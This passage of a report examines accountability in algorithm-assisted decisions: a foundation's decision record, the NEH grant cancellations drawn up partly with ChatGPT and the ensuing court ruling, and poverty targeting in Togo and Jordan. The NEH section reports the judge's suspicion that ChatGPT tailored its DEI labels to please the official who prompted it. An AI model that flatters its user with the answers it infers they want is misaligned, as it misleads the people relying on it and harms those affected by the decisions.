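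Few of these safeguards are legal requirements for a grantmaking charity in England and Wales.

| Safeguard | Position under the Charity Commission's guidance | Other rules and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Board responsibility for delegated decisions | Required | US state law imposes similar duties on directors |
| Relevant criteria | Required, but no rule that trustees write them down before using a model | SMU DataArts recommends checking a tool's scores against programme goals |
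| Named owner | Terms of reference and reporting lines expected for any delegation | Westrick recommends shared ownership |
| Record of reasons | Recommended, with more detail for significant decisions | MacArthur checks whether a tool's logs are auditable |
| Testing before use | No specific rule | SMU DataArts recommends it |
| Telling applicants about AI | No specific rule | TAG recommends it, and the GitLab Foundation does it |
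| Manual review or appeal | No specific rule | TAG recommends manual review on request |

Data protection law can give individuals rights to notice and human review when a machine alone decides about them, but many foundation applicants are organisations. US tax law requires a private foundation to get Internal Revenue Service approval of its selection procedure before it funds individuals' study or travel, and the procedure must be objective and nondiscriminatory. A foundation that later adds a model should check whether the approval still covers its procedure.

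A foundation can turn the recommendations into binding rules for its staff. Applicants benefit only if the foundation also tells them about the rules and gives someone the power to act on a breach.

### A decision record for one refused application

The Charity Commission advises trustees to keep minutes that let someone understand the issues and the reasons for a decision. Board minutes will rarely explain one refusal among hundreds, so a foundation that uses a model needs a separate decision record for each application. In the invented record that follows, a youth charity has asked for £30,000, and a model has scored its application out of ten on three criteria.

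| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Board minute, 3 March: the model may score applications but may not reject them | Who chose the tool? |
| Tool and owner | Model name and version; the grants director, Shah, selected it and can suspend it | Who chose the tool? |
| Criteria | Approved by the board on 10 March: need 40%, plan 40%, finances 20%; 6.5 or above goes to the panel, and an officer decides the rest | Who set the criterion? |
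| Instructions | Full text of the prompt, written by the data officer, Reid | Who set the criterion? |
| Input | Application form and budget; accounts left out because they show bank details | Who set the criterion? (what the model applied it to) |
| Output | Need 8, plan 7, finances 2; total 6.4; "no evidence of reserves" | Who set the criterion? (how the model applied it) |
| Reading before the output | Programme officer, Owen, read the form for 25 minutes and marked it "borderline" | Who looked at the refusal? |
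| Reading after the output | Owen changed "borderline" to "refuse", citing the lack of reserves | Who looked at the refusal? |
| Decision and signature | Director, Ellis, refused on 20 May after reading Owen's note and the output, but not the form | Who signed? |
| Notice | Applicant knew about the AI before applying and did not opt out; letter of 21 May gave the reason | Where could the applicant complain? |
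| Complaint | To a trustee who took no part, within 30 days; the trustee can order a new review | Where could the applicant complain? |

The total of 6.4 is 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 2. Suppose the charity complains that its accounts show six months of reserves. The trustee can see from the input field that the model never received the accounts, and from the output field that it treated their absence as a weakness. If a proper reading of the accounts raises the finance score to 6, the total becomes 7.2 and the application goes to the panel.

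Without the input field, the trustee would have only Owen's reason for the refusal and the charity's denial. The record also shows that Owen changed the verdict after seeing the output and that Ellis signed without opening the application. One changed verdict does not prove automation bias, since Owen might have had a good reason to change it. But across 200 records, the foundation could count how often officers move towards the model's score and how often they move away.

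Staff should not have to write all of this by hand. The grants system can save the prompt, input, output and times automatically, which also prevents people from changing the sequence afterwards. Owen and Ellis would still have to write their own reasons, and a record cannot guarantee that those reasons are honest or complete. The record also contains confidential material, so the foundation has to limit who can open it and decide how long to keep it.

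The trustee's most useful step after upholding the complaint would be to search the other records for missing accounts. The same omission may have lowered the scores of applicants who never complained, and the foundation could reopen their cases too.

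## The US humanities endowment: 1,400 grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

Between 1 and 3 April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees of the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) received letters ending their grants, which were together worth over $100 million. It was the largest mass cancellation in the history of NEH, a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump had created to cut spending, had drawn up the list, partly by asking ChatGPT whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Grantees had to sue to find out how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

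Most of the evidence is in the *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, in which Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, declared the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026. The government first gave her 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned AI. After she ordered it to fill the gaps, it produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets of ChatGPT's answers. The two officials and NEH's acting head also testified under oath, so the evidence about how they used the chatbot is unusually direct.

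### How NEH normally awards and ends a grant

Panels of outside reviewers assess each application to NEH, and staff then make a recommendation. The application next goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the agency's Chair and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints for their knowledge of the field. The Chair makes the final decision, but by law may not approve or refuse an application before receiving the Council's recommendation, unless the Council takes unreasonably long. The Council can let the Chair act alone on requests of $30,000 or less, but it reviews those decisions afterwards.

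The Chair can disagree with the Council but rarely does. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official and former acting chair, testified that chairs followed the Council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review.

Cancelling a grant was even rarer. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in roughly two decades at NEH, and in those the grantee had broken the terms. The law covers what the Chair may do when a particular grantee fails to fulfil the purpose of an award, but it has no procedure for withdrawing grants in bulk because a new government dislikes their subjects.

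Grantees had planned their work around this stability. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant, due to start on 1 May 2025, for a book about a temple theft. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian partway through his grant, said its terms barred him from teaching and left him without other income.

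### From staff ratings to a chatbot

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH's staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021, when President Biden took office, and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that they did this to identify grants for possible termination. This first screening, by people who knew the agency's programmes, did not end any grants.

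Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects before joining the administration. Fox had already searched NEH's grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". He had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent.

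The next day Wolfson sent them the staff ratings. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted each project's short description into ChatGPT with the same prompt each time, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to "Begin with 'Yes.' or 'No.' followed by a brief explanation." The results fill 1,162 rows of a spreadsheet.

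Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection counted. One of the President's orders told agencies to identify grantees that had received money to provide or advance DEI. A history of segregation relates to DEI without providing or advancing it, as do many other humanities subjects. Staff could rate a weak connection "low", but ChatGPT had to answer yes or no. It also received only the description, because Fox and Cavanaugh did not consult the applications, the reviewers' assessments or the projects' websites.

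Some of the answers were absurd. ChatGPT labelled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, as DEI because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. It gave the same label to a scholarly edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome because it would contribute "to understanding Roman history and law". For a third project, on how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes, the explanation only summarised the project and ended with "#DEI".

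Anyone who compared these explanations with the descriptions could have quickly seen the mistakes. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with its reasoning.

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. This is possible, since language models tend to agree with their users, but the evidence is mixed. ChatGPT answered "No" for some projects, including one in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. The wording "relate at all" could by itself explain many of the bad answers. Fox could have checked by running the same descriptions again, asking whether each project was unrelated to DEI, and comparing the results.

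### How much the answers changed

ChatGPT made one kind of judgement in this process, and people made the rest.

| Choice | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which grants to examine | NEH's leaders and DOGE, who concentrated on those made under President Biden |
| What should count against a grant | The President's orders, then Fox's keywords and prompt |
| What "DEI" meant | NEH staff in their ratings; ChatGPT wherever Fox relied on its answers |
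| Whether a description matched | NEH staff first, then ChatGPT |
| What should follow from a "Yes" | Fox and Cavanaugh, who cancelled the grant |
| What should follow from a "No" | Fox and Cavanaugh, who usually cancelled the grant anyway |
| Whether to correct a bad answer | Fox and Cavanaugh, who turned down McDonald's request |

The last three choices appear to have mattered most. The DOGE officials listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and kept only about 40 from the Biden years. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were marked as DEI and about 420 were not. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so they kept must also have been unmarked. The officials therefore kept only 9% of the roughly 460 unmarked grants.

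A "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, but most grants without one were cancelled too. If ChatGPT had correctly answered "No" for the Roman laws project and officials had treated it like other unmarked grants, it would have had only about a one in eleven chance of surviving. Its chance may have been even lower, because the surviving grants were largely for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

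McMahon writes that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 marked grants on the basis of DEI alone. But she also concludes that officials targeted the whole group because the previous administration had awarded the grants, which makes it doubtful that DEI was the only basis. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. For many grants, ChatGPT probably supplied a written reason for a cancellation that officials would have made anyway.

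The chatbot still mattered. Fox used it on grants that NEH's own staff had found unconnected to the President's orders, and a "Yes" gave him something to set against their judgement. It also let one person with no background in the humanities produce more than a thousand explanations that looked like the outcome of a review. Without it, the process would have taken longer and NEH's leaders would have had more time to object.

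### Whose decision it was

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were getting "pressure from the top" and would prefer McDonald to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. In an email on 1 April he told Fox that where the spreadsheet's rationale showed that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

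DOGE staff then wrote the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside NEH's official system. On 3 April Fox told McDonald that 1,208 of 1,220 letters to organisations had gone out. The letters used standard wording about the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and did not mention ChatGPT or explain what was wrong with the grantee's own project. They also accused grantees of failing to comply with their grant terms, though nobody had checked. The only contact given was McDonald's email address, for "only urgent questions".

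The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider". Although a signature would normally be strong evidence for this, McMahon examined what McDonald had been able to do. He had not chosen the grants, could not get one removed from the list and could not explain why some had not been cancelled. When lawyers showed him ChatGPT's rationales, he agreed that several made no sense. NEH's director of research programmes had told grantees that "this was not an agency decision".

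McMahon concluded that DOGE had decided to cancel the grants and that McDonald's name was "a fig leaf". She considered the evidence so one-sided that McDonald's testimony did not create a factual dispute that required a trial.

McDonald distrusted some of the output and said so in writing, but two other people had taken away his power to act on his doubts. Knowing that ChatGPT was involved would have strengthened his objections but not restored that power. People who propose human sign-off usually worry about a different problem, that the signatory will trust the machine too much. McDonald's position also resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since grantees who wanted to complain had only his name and address.

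However, he held the legal authority, and DOGE needed his name to make the letters look valid. He could have refused to let DOGE use it, or asked the National Council to intervene. McMahon had to decide who had exercised power over the grants, not how much blame he deserved for letting DOGE use his name. This is a version of the problem of many hands, but with much better evidence than usual about what each person did.

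### The three grounds of the ruling

#### Viewpoint discrimination

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, but the government may still choose what to fund and may pay people to deliver its own message. McMahon found that NEH's grants are different because Congress created the agency to support the independent work of scholars and writers. When the government funds private speech of this kind, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the opinions expressed.

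The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let officials bar family-planning clinics from using certain federal funds to promote abortion. McMahon replied that Congress itself had restricted those funds, and that the responsible official had written the rules for applying the restriction. Congress gave NEH nearly the opposite instruction in the agency's founding law, where it authorised NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority and tribal communities and told it to pay particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

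She also held that the government punished grantees for a supposed political association when it cancelled grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. This part of the ruling covers the grants that nobody had labelled as DEI.

One weakness in the argument is that "relates at all to DEI" selects projects by subject as much as by opinion, and every humanities funder has to prefer some subjects to others. A documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans, for example, need not take any position on present-day diversity policy. McMahon's answer is that if officials cancelled a project because they thought it expressed a disfavoured view, it does not matter whether they were right. This also explains why grantees whose projects were misclassified won along with the others.

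#### Equal protection

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from treating people unequally on grounds such as race without a very strong justification. McMahon found that race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics were grounds for ending grants in Fox's keywords and many of ChatGPT's explanations. Fox accepted ChatGPT's label for the massacre documentary and explained in testimony that the film was "focused on a singular race".

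Two projects about veterans show the effect. One planned discussions of the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT labelled it as DEI because the project recognised their contributions. For the other, the reading programme in West Texas, ChatGPT answered "No" because the project "focuses on veterans". The projects also differed in other ways, so this is a weaker comparison than the matched applications that SMU DataArts recommends, but ChatGPT's explanations identify the feature that mattered.

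A higher court might question whether to compare projects by subject, because the equal protection guarantee protects people, and a scholar of Black history may be of any race. The government argued that it had not classified anyone by a protected characteristic, so the court should apply a much more lenient test. McMahon held that the cancellations would fail even that test, because a project's connection with a particular group has no bearing on its merit or on whether it wastes money.

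#### No statutory authority

Federal bodies have only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives them. Congress gave the NEH Chair the power to decide on the agency's grants and gave DOGE no power over them. The President's orders also left decisions to agency heads, with DOGE teams advising them.

In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", in an attempt to keep DOGE's records out of reach of the freedom of information law. If that was true, DOGE could not lawfully cancel a grant. The government therefore had to show that McDonald had made the decisions, but the emails showed that he had not.

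This ground does not depend on the officials' views on DEI or the use of ChatGPT. The cancellations would have failed on it even if Fox had read every application carefully and chosen well.

### AI as the government's instrument

The government's lawyers also tried to distance it from the labels, arguing that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant and inform the rationale. McMahon took them to be suggesting that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and held that there was "no distinction" between the government and ChatGPT, its "chosen instrument".

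She noted that DOGE picked the tool, wrote the prompt and set the criterion. Fox then copied the answers into the lists without any meaningful check, and DOGE cancelled the grants. She reasoned that when a government adopts a model's classifications as part of an official act, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. She added that lawyers who file briefs with AI-invented case citations could make the same excuse, but they mostly accept their punishment instead.

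This is a practical answer to Matthias's responsibility gap, which depends on the machine's behaviour being unpredictable. Fox could not predict how ChatGPT would interpret "DEI". On a strict reading of Matthias, that would count in his favour, but McMahon counted it against the government. Fox had also testified that he did nothing to keep ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race. He could have taken steps to prevent this without understanding how the model worked.

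The court was deciding whether the government had broken the law, whereas Matthias was writing about blame, so his argument may still hold in harder cases. But someone whose grant was cancelled mainly wants a person who is answerable for the decision and able to reverse it, and McMahon's rule provides both, whether or not the machine was predictable.

### What the ruling leaves open about AI

McMahon did not forbid agencies to use AI on grants. Her three grounds would still apply if Fox had sorted the descriptions by hand, and his keyword search was among the acts that violated equal protection. A Chair who used a model to find overdue reports or match applications with reviewers would not face these objections.

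She also did not rule on the claim that bears most directly on how carefully an agency must use a model. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or capricious, for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The grantees had argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering them individually was arbitrary or capricious. She left this claim undecided because the grantees had won on other grounds and recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants.

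As a result, the opinion does not establish how accurate a model has to be, whether an agency must test it before use, or how closely an official must check its answers. A future Chair might use a model to enforce a lawful criterion, such as a limit on overhead costs, and cancel a hundred grants, ten of them by mistake. None of McMahon's three grounds would clearly help the recipients of those ten grants.

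An official who reads every file and often departs from the model has made their own judgement rather than "adopting" the model's output, in McMahon's phrase, and the model's faults may then matter less. McMahon did not need to decide at what point between that official and Fox checking becomes a formality. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant, so she did not consider whether a supplier shares the responsibility. Her decision is from a single trial court, so other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

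### Reinstatement and payment

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters, notify every affected grantee and never cancel these grants again on the same or similar grounds. Her order covers people who did not sue, because she let the individual plaintiffs represent nearly everyone who had lost a grant. She declined to punish the government for deleted messages on Signal, a private messaging app. The plaintiffs had won without the messages, and had not proved that officials deleted them to hide evidence. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official roles, so they face no personal penalty under the ruling.

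The judge did not order NEH to pay anyone. In general, only the Court of Federal Claims can hear a contract claim against the US government for more than $10,000, and that court cannot strike down an unconstitutional decision. A grantee may therefore need one court to declare a cancellation void and another to award the money. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear the claim while a case on the same facts is open in the other court, which can add years to the process.

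Grantees had already waited a long time for their money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that in 2025 Judge McMahon suspended the cancellations and stopped NEH from giving the money to others, but did not order payment. The scholarly associations appealed her dismissal of some of their claims that August, and the appeals court refused to speed up the case. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, told its members late that year that NEH would release no more funds while the lawsuit continued.

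After the ruling, NEH began to reinstate the grants. NEH's *Reinstatement FAQs* (2026), published in June, require each grantee to submit a form by a deadline and answer any questions about the project, its budget, its staff and a revised timetable. The FAQs explain how grantees can get paid but don't show that they have been. Grantees who have since taken another job or lost a collaborator may be unable to resume the work.

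The government had 60 days to appeal, so the June instructions do not show whether it meant to accept the ruling. Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed* quotes a White House spokesperson who expected the administration to be "vindicated" as the case went on.

In November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case about two agencies' attempts to cancel grants to University of California researchers over DEI, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The case appears to be the one that produced *Thakur v. Trump*, an appeals court decision that McMahon relied on for her view that DEI is a viewpoint. The refusal leaves the lower court's decision against the administration in place, but it does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with that decision.

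### Federal rules on AI and grant approval

On 3 April 2025, as the last letters went out, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to important government services. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for affected people to seek human review and appeal. Agencies had a year to put these safeguards in place, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

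If these safeguards had applied to Fox's prompt, a test on a few dozen grants would have exposed answers like the one about Roman law. But the definition is open to argument, because an official could call the chatbot an intermediary step, as Fox did, and deny that its output was a principal basis for any decision. The small number of unmarked grants that survived would lend that claim some support. The memorandum is also an instruction from the White House to agencies, so a grantee could not normally sue to enforce it. It works best when someone inside the agency is willing to stop a project, and the people at NEH who might have done so had lost control.

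The President's August 2025 order on federal grantmaking requires each agency to have senior political appointees review new funding announcements and discretionary grants, to check that they fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. Peer reviewers may still give advice, but the appointees must use their own judgement and not routinely defer to others. Agencies must also write grant terms that let them end an award if it no longer serves those priorities.

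This would fix only part of what went wrong at NEH, because an official inside the agency would have to make the decision and could be questioned about it. An appointee who rejects projects for their viewpoint or for the race of the people they study would still face the same constitutional limits, and NEH's Chair must still wait for the Council's recommendation. The new termination terms may make lawful cancellations easier, which would give grantees less security than they had before 2025.

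The order's warning about deference is aimed at peer review, but it ought to apply to software too. Political appointees must review many awards, often in fields they don't know, so they will be tempted to use a model that labels each one. It would be odd to require appointees to think independently of a panel of historians but let them accept a one-line answer from a chatbot.

The Pentagon also funds university research, and under a 2026 plan it would use software to screen the academics it supports. Unlike Fox's prompt, which dealt with projects, this screening deals with people, so an error could follow a researcher from one application to the next. If the software confused two scientists with the same name, for example, the wrong one might lose a grant without learning why. Under McMahon's reasoning, the Pentagon would be responsible for that mistake if the researcher could discover it.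 At NEH, finding out what had happened took a lawsuit and a court order for the missing documents.

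## Cash aid in Togo and Jordan: predicting who is poor enough

The humanities grantees had professional associations and lawyers who could force officials to hand over the spreadsheets. People who apply for cash aid rarely have either, though a refusal may leave them unable to pay for food or rent. Most people in poor countries also have no payslip or tax return, so a government has to estimate who is poor, which is hard to do accurately.

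The usual tool is a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's income or spending from facts an official can check, such as the number of children, the type of roof and whether anyone owns a car. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Jordan uses one to rank families. Togo had no register of households to use for such a test when the pandemic began, so it predicted poverty from phone records.

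### How Novissi chose its recipients

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020. Applicants registered and received the money by mobile phone, and a basic handset was enough. The first phase paid about $20 a month to roughly 510,000 people around the capital, Lomé, whose voter registration listed an informal job.

The government next decided to extend aid to the countryside by paying the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. But it had no canton-level poverty map and no list of poor people. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) developed a two-step method to supply both, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

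For the map, the researchers used estimates of relative wealth for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, from a model trained on satellite images and on household surveys in neighbouring countries. They averaged the estimates in each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people, and ranked the cantons.

In September 2020, Togo's statistics institute phoned rural phone users to ask about their households and belongings, and got usable answers from 8,915 of them. The researchers turned these answers into poverty scores with a 12-item proxy means test. They trained a model to predict the scores from people's phone histories, including when and where they called, how many contacts they had and how they used mobile data and mobile money. Togo's two phone companies supplied records for about 5.8 million subscribers, so the model could also score people who had not been interviewed. The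 researchers replaced the phone numbers in these records with codes.

The phone model was therefore predicting another prediction, the proxy means test score, which accounted for about 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide. The phone model's scores correlated with the test scores at 0.41. A version that used only the places people called from reached 0.35, so much of the model's predictive power came from geography.

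The government set the two aims, ran the platform and required a voter card. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, administered the rural programme with the government. It also provided the initial $4 million, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*. The researchers built the models and later evaluated them. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that the programme ran from November 2020 to August 2021, with five monthly payments to each recipient. GiveDirectly reports that more than 138,500 people were paid.

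### How a fixed budget turns errors into exclusions

Suppose an aid programme can pay three of six people, and a model predicts how much each of them consumes per day.

| Person | Actual consumption | Predicted consumption | Among the three poorest? | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.80 | $0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| B | $0.95 | $1.40 | Yes | No |
| C | $1.10 | $1.05 | Yes | Yes |
| D | $1.25 | $1.00 | No | Yes |
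| E | $1.40 | $1.35 | No | No |
| F | $1.70 | $1.45 | No | No |

The model gets the average right, at $1.20, and five of its six predictions are within 25 cents of the true figure. But its prediction for B is 45 cents too high, perhaps because she shares her phone with a better-off neighbour, and she loses her place to D. The exclusion error is one in three. Because the number of payments is fixed, each payment to someone outside the poorest group means that someone in that group goes without.

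The mistake harms only B, the second poorest. A fourth payment would go to E, so the programme would have to pay five of the six people before it reached B.

Novissi's rural budget covered 29% of the people who registered. In the evaluation, the phone model identified 47% of the poorest 29%. At that rate, for every 1,000 people, the programme would pay 290, including about 136 of the poorest 290. The other 154 of the poorest would get nothing. Choosing recipients at random would have reached about 84 of the poorest 290.

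The researchers estimated that about 760 of the 1,000 lived below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day, so at least 470 of them would have received nothing even if the model had ranked everyone perfectly. The budget caused most of this exclusion, and the model's errors determined which poor people were left out.

### What the evaluation found

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues compared the methods by simulating whom each would have paid among the people in two surveys, then checking the results against a more direct measure of poverty. They used the 2020 phone survey to simulate the actual rural programme. To simulate a hypothetical national programme, they used 4,171 households from a 2018–19 in-person survey that had recorded what people consumed.

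| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, imagined national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test with a full household register | Not tested | 37% |

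The researchers summarise the gain over geographic targeting as a 4% to 21% relative reduction in exclusion errors, a range that covers both columns. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, attributes the whole range to the rural programme, but the rural reduction was 13% to 21%. GiveDirectly's account, based on an earlier working paper, gives 8–14%, which matches the rural difference in percentage points. It adds that 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid as a result. Because the number of payments was fixed, this must mean that more of the poorest people received aid, not that there were more recipients overall.

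A full register would have done much better. The proxy means test missed 37% of the poorest in the national simulation, compared with 50% for the phone model. The researchers caution that 37% is probably the best such a test could do, because they built and tested it on the same survey. Togo had no time to compile a register during a pandemic, so in 2020 the government could choose only among the other options in the table.

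The rural figures are less certain than the national ones. The phone survey could not measure consumption, so "the poorest" in the rural column are the people with the lowest proxy scores. A proxy test designed for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation in consumption there. If the proxy scores miss many poor people, the true exclusion error could be well above 53%.

Prioritising farm workers is the most interesting option in the table for accountability. It did nearly as well as the phone model in the rural programme and slightly better in the national simulation. Anyone can understand the rule, and a farmer registered as a driver could point out the mistake. The government did not consider this option, although it had the data.

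Many people dropped out before the model ranked anyone. Applicants needed a voter card, a SIM card and enough literacy to complete a short menu. Of 245,454 people who tried to register, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. About 27% of the registrations came from SIM cards with no recent outgoing calls or texts, so the model had no data to score them with.

These requirements also limit the researchers' fairness check, which covered only heads of household with phones. Within that group, they found that the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and that differences between ethnic and religious groups were small. In rural Togo, 71% of men and 33% of women owned a phone in 2018–19, so the requirement to have one probably excluded more women than any error in the scores did. The model's accuracy also varied by region, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection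 Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

### Decaying models and newer programmes

The researchers finished their phone survey just before the rural payments began, which is the best case for such a model. When they repeated the exercise with a model and phone records about 18 months old, the share of payments reaching the poorest fell by 10–14%. That drop removes most of the model's advantage over geographic targeting.

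*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) looked for the same decay in Haiti. It matched 505 people's phone records with surveys of their belongings in 2018 and 2021. The predictions of a model trained on the first survey had a correlation of 0.44 with wealth in 2018 and 0.37 with wealth in 2021. The paper suggests that the correlation fell because some households had become richer or poorer relative to others, the pandemic had changed how people used their phones, and many conversations had moved to apps such as WhatsApp, which leave less information in phone records.

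Retraining may not solve this. In Haiti, a new model trained on the later survey reached only 0.32, worse than the old model. The sample is small, so the difference may be due to chance. But phone records may also have become a poorer guide to wealth, in which case a new survey would not restore the lost accuracy.

Proxy means tests go out of date too. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used ten years of surveys from four African countries. Even with current data, the tests had an average error rate of 42.4%, which rose by 1.7 percentage points a year. Governments typically update the data every five to eight years, by which time the error rate would be 51% to 56%. About three-quarters of the increase came from old information about households, and the rest from old formulas. They recommend updating both every one to three years.

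More complex formulas are unlikely to help much. In nine African countries, *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) compared ordinary regression with XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, on the same survey data. XGBoost explained slightly more of the variation between households in four countries and slightly less in five. In Ethiopia, neither method explained more than 14% of the variation.

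*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to choose 22,000 of 106,000 households in Bangladesh for $300 each: phone records, proxy means tests and villagers' rankings of their neighbours. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but it requires visiting every household, which costs money that could otherwise go to recipients. Phone records were therefore better value when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. The paper estimates that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. This makes it a serious option outside emergencies, and governments that adopt it permanently will have less excuse for lacking an appeal process.

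### Jordan's 57 indicators

Jordan launched its Takaful cash programme in 2019. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs it with World Bank financing. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, 45 of them with applicants, and on replies from the fund, the Bank and other donors. The applicants were not a representative sample, and many could only guess why the fund had refused them, so their accounts show how the ranking can go wrong but not how often. Human Rights Watch also opposes poverty targeting in principle and wants universal benefits for groups such as children and older people.

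The fund first checks eligibility using data from 37 government agencies. An algorithm then ranks the eligible families on 57 indicators, and the fund pays the poorest first until it runs out of places. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so Takaful could pay about 30% of them, almost the same share as Novissi. The others learned by text message or online that they were "not among the poorest."

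The fund explained how some of the indicators work but refused to disclose the full list or the weights, which it described as internal and "constantly changing."

| Information | Effect on the family | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Car less than five years old | Excluded | The family may need it to earn a living |
| Older car | Lower priority | Villagers use old cars to fetch water and firewood |
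| Business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more | Excluded | The owner may be deep in debt |
| Smaller business | Its value counts towards income | The business may make no profit |
| Livestock | Each animal counts as a set amount of income | Actual earnings may be lower |
| High electricity or water use | Lower priority | Poor insulation and old appliances increase bills |
| More Jordanian members | Higher priority | A Jordanian woman's foreign husband and their children do not count |

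A family could therefore lose its place because of ordinary assets that brought in no money. Mariam, who lives in one of Jordan's poorest villages, lost her payments in 2022 and blamed the car, which her family sometimes could not afford to fill with diesel. The fund replied that about a quarter of Takaful's recipients owned cars. This shows that owning an old car does not automatically disqualify a family, but it does not show whether the algorithm gives the car the right weight. To test that, the fund would have to compare the actual living standards of car owners it refused with those of families it paid.

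The application form introduced another error. Applicants said it would not accept expenses higher than their income, while the fund said it allowed a gap of about 20%. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had raised the income or lowered the expenses they reported to get past this check. If the reported income was higher than the algorithm's estimate, the fund used it for the ranking. One man who had lost his job entered an income of 300 dinars a month to avoid an error message, which may have moved him down the list.

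### Complaints, replies and changes since

Refused families could appeal to the fund online, by phone or at a branch, and the fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had 107 employees working on Takaful, so even if all of them had handled only appeals, each would have had more than 900. The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or roughly 100 per operator each working day. The fund said it had responded to 98% of grievances, but a response may only repeat the refusal.

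In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75% of applicants did not know they could complain about registration, and 67% had not heard of the helpline.

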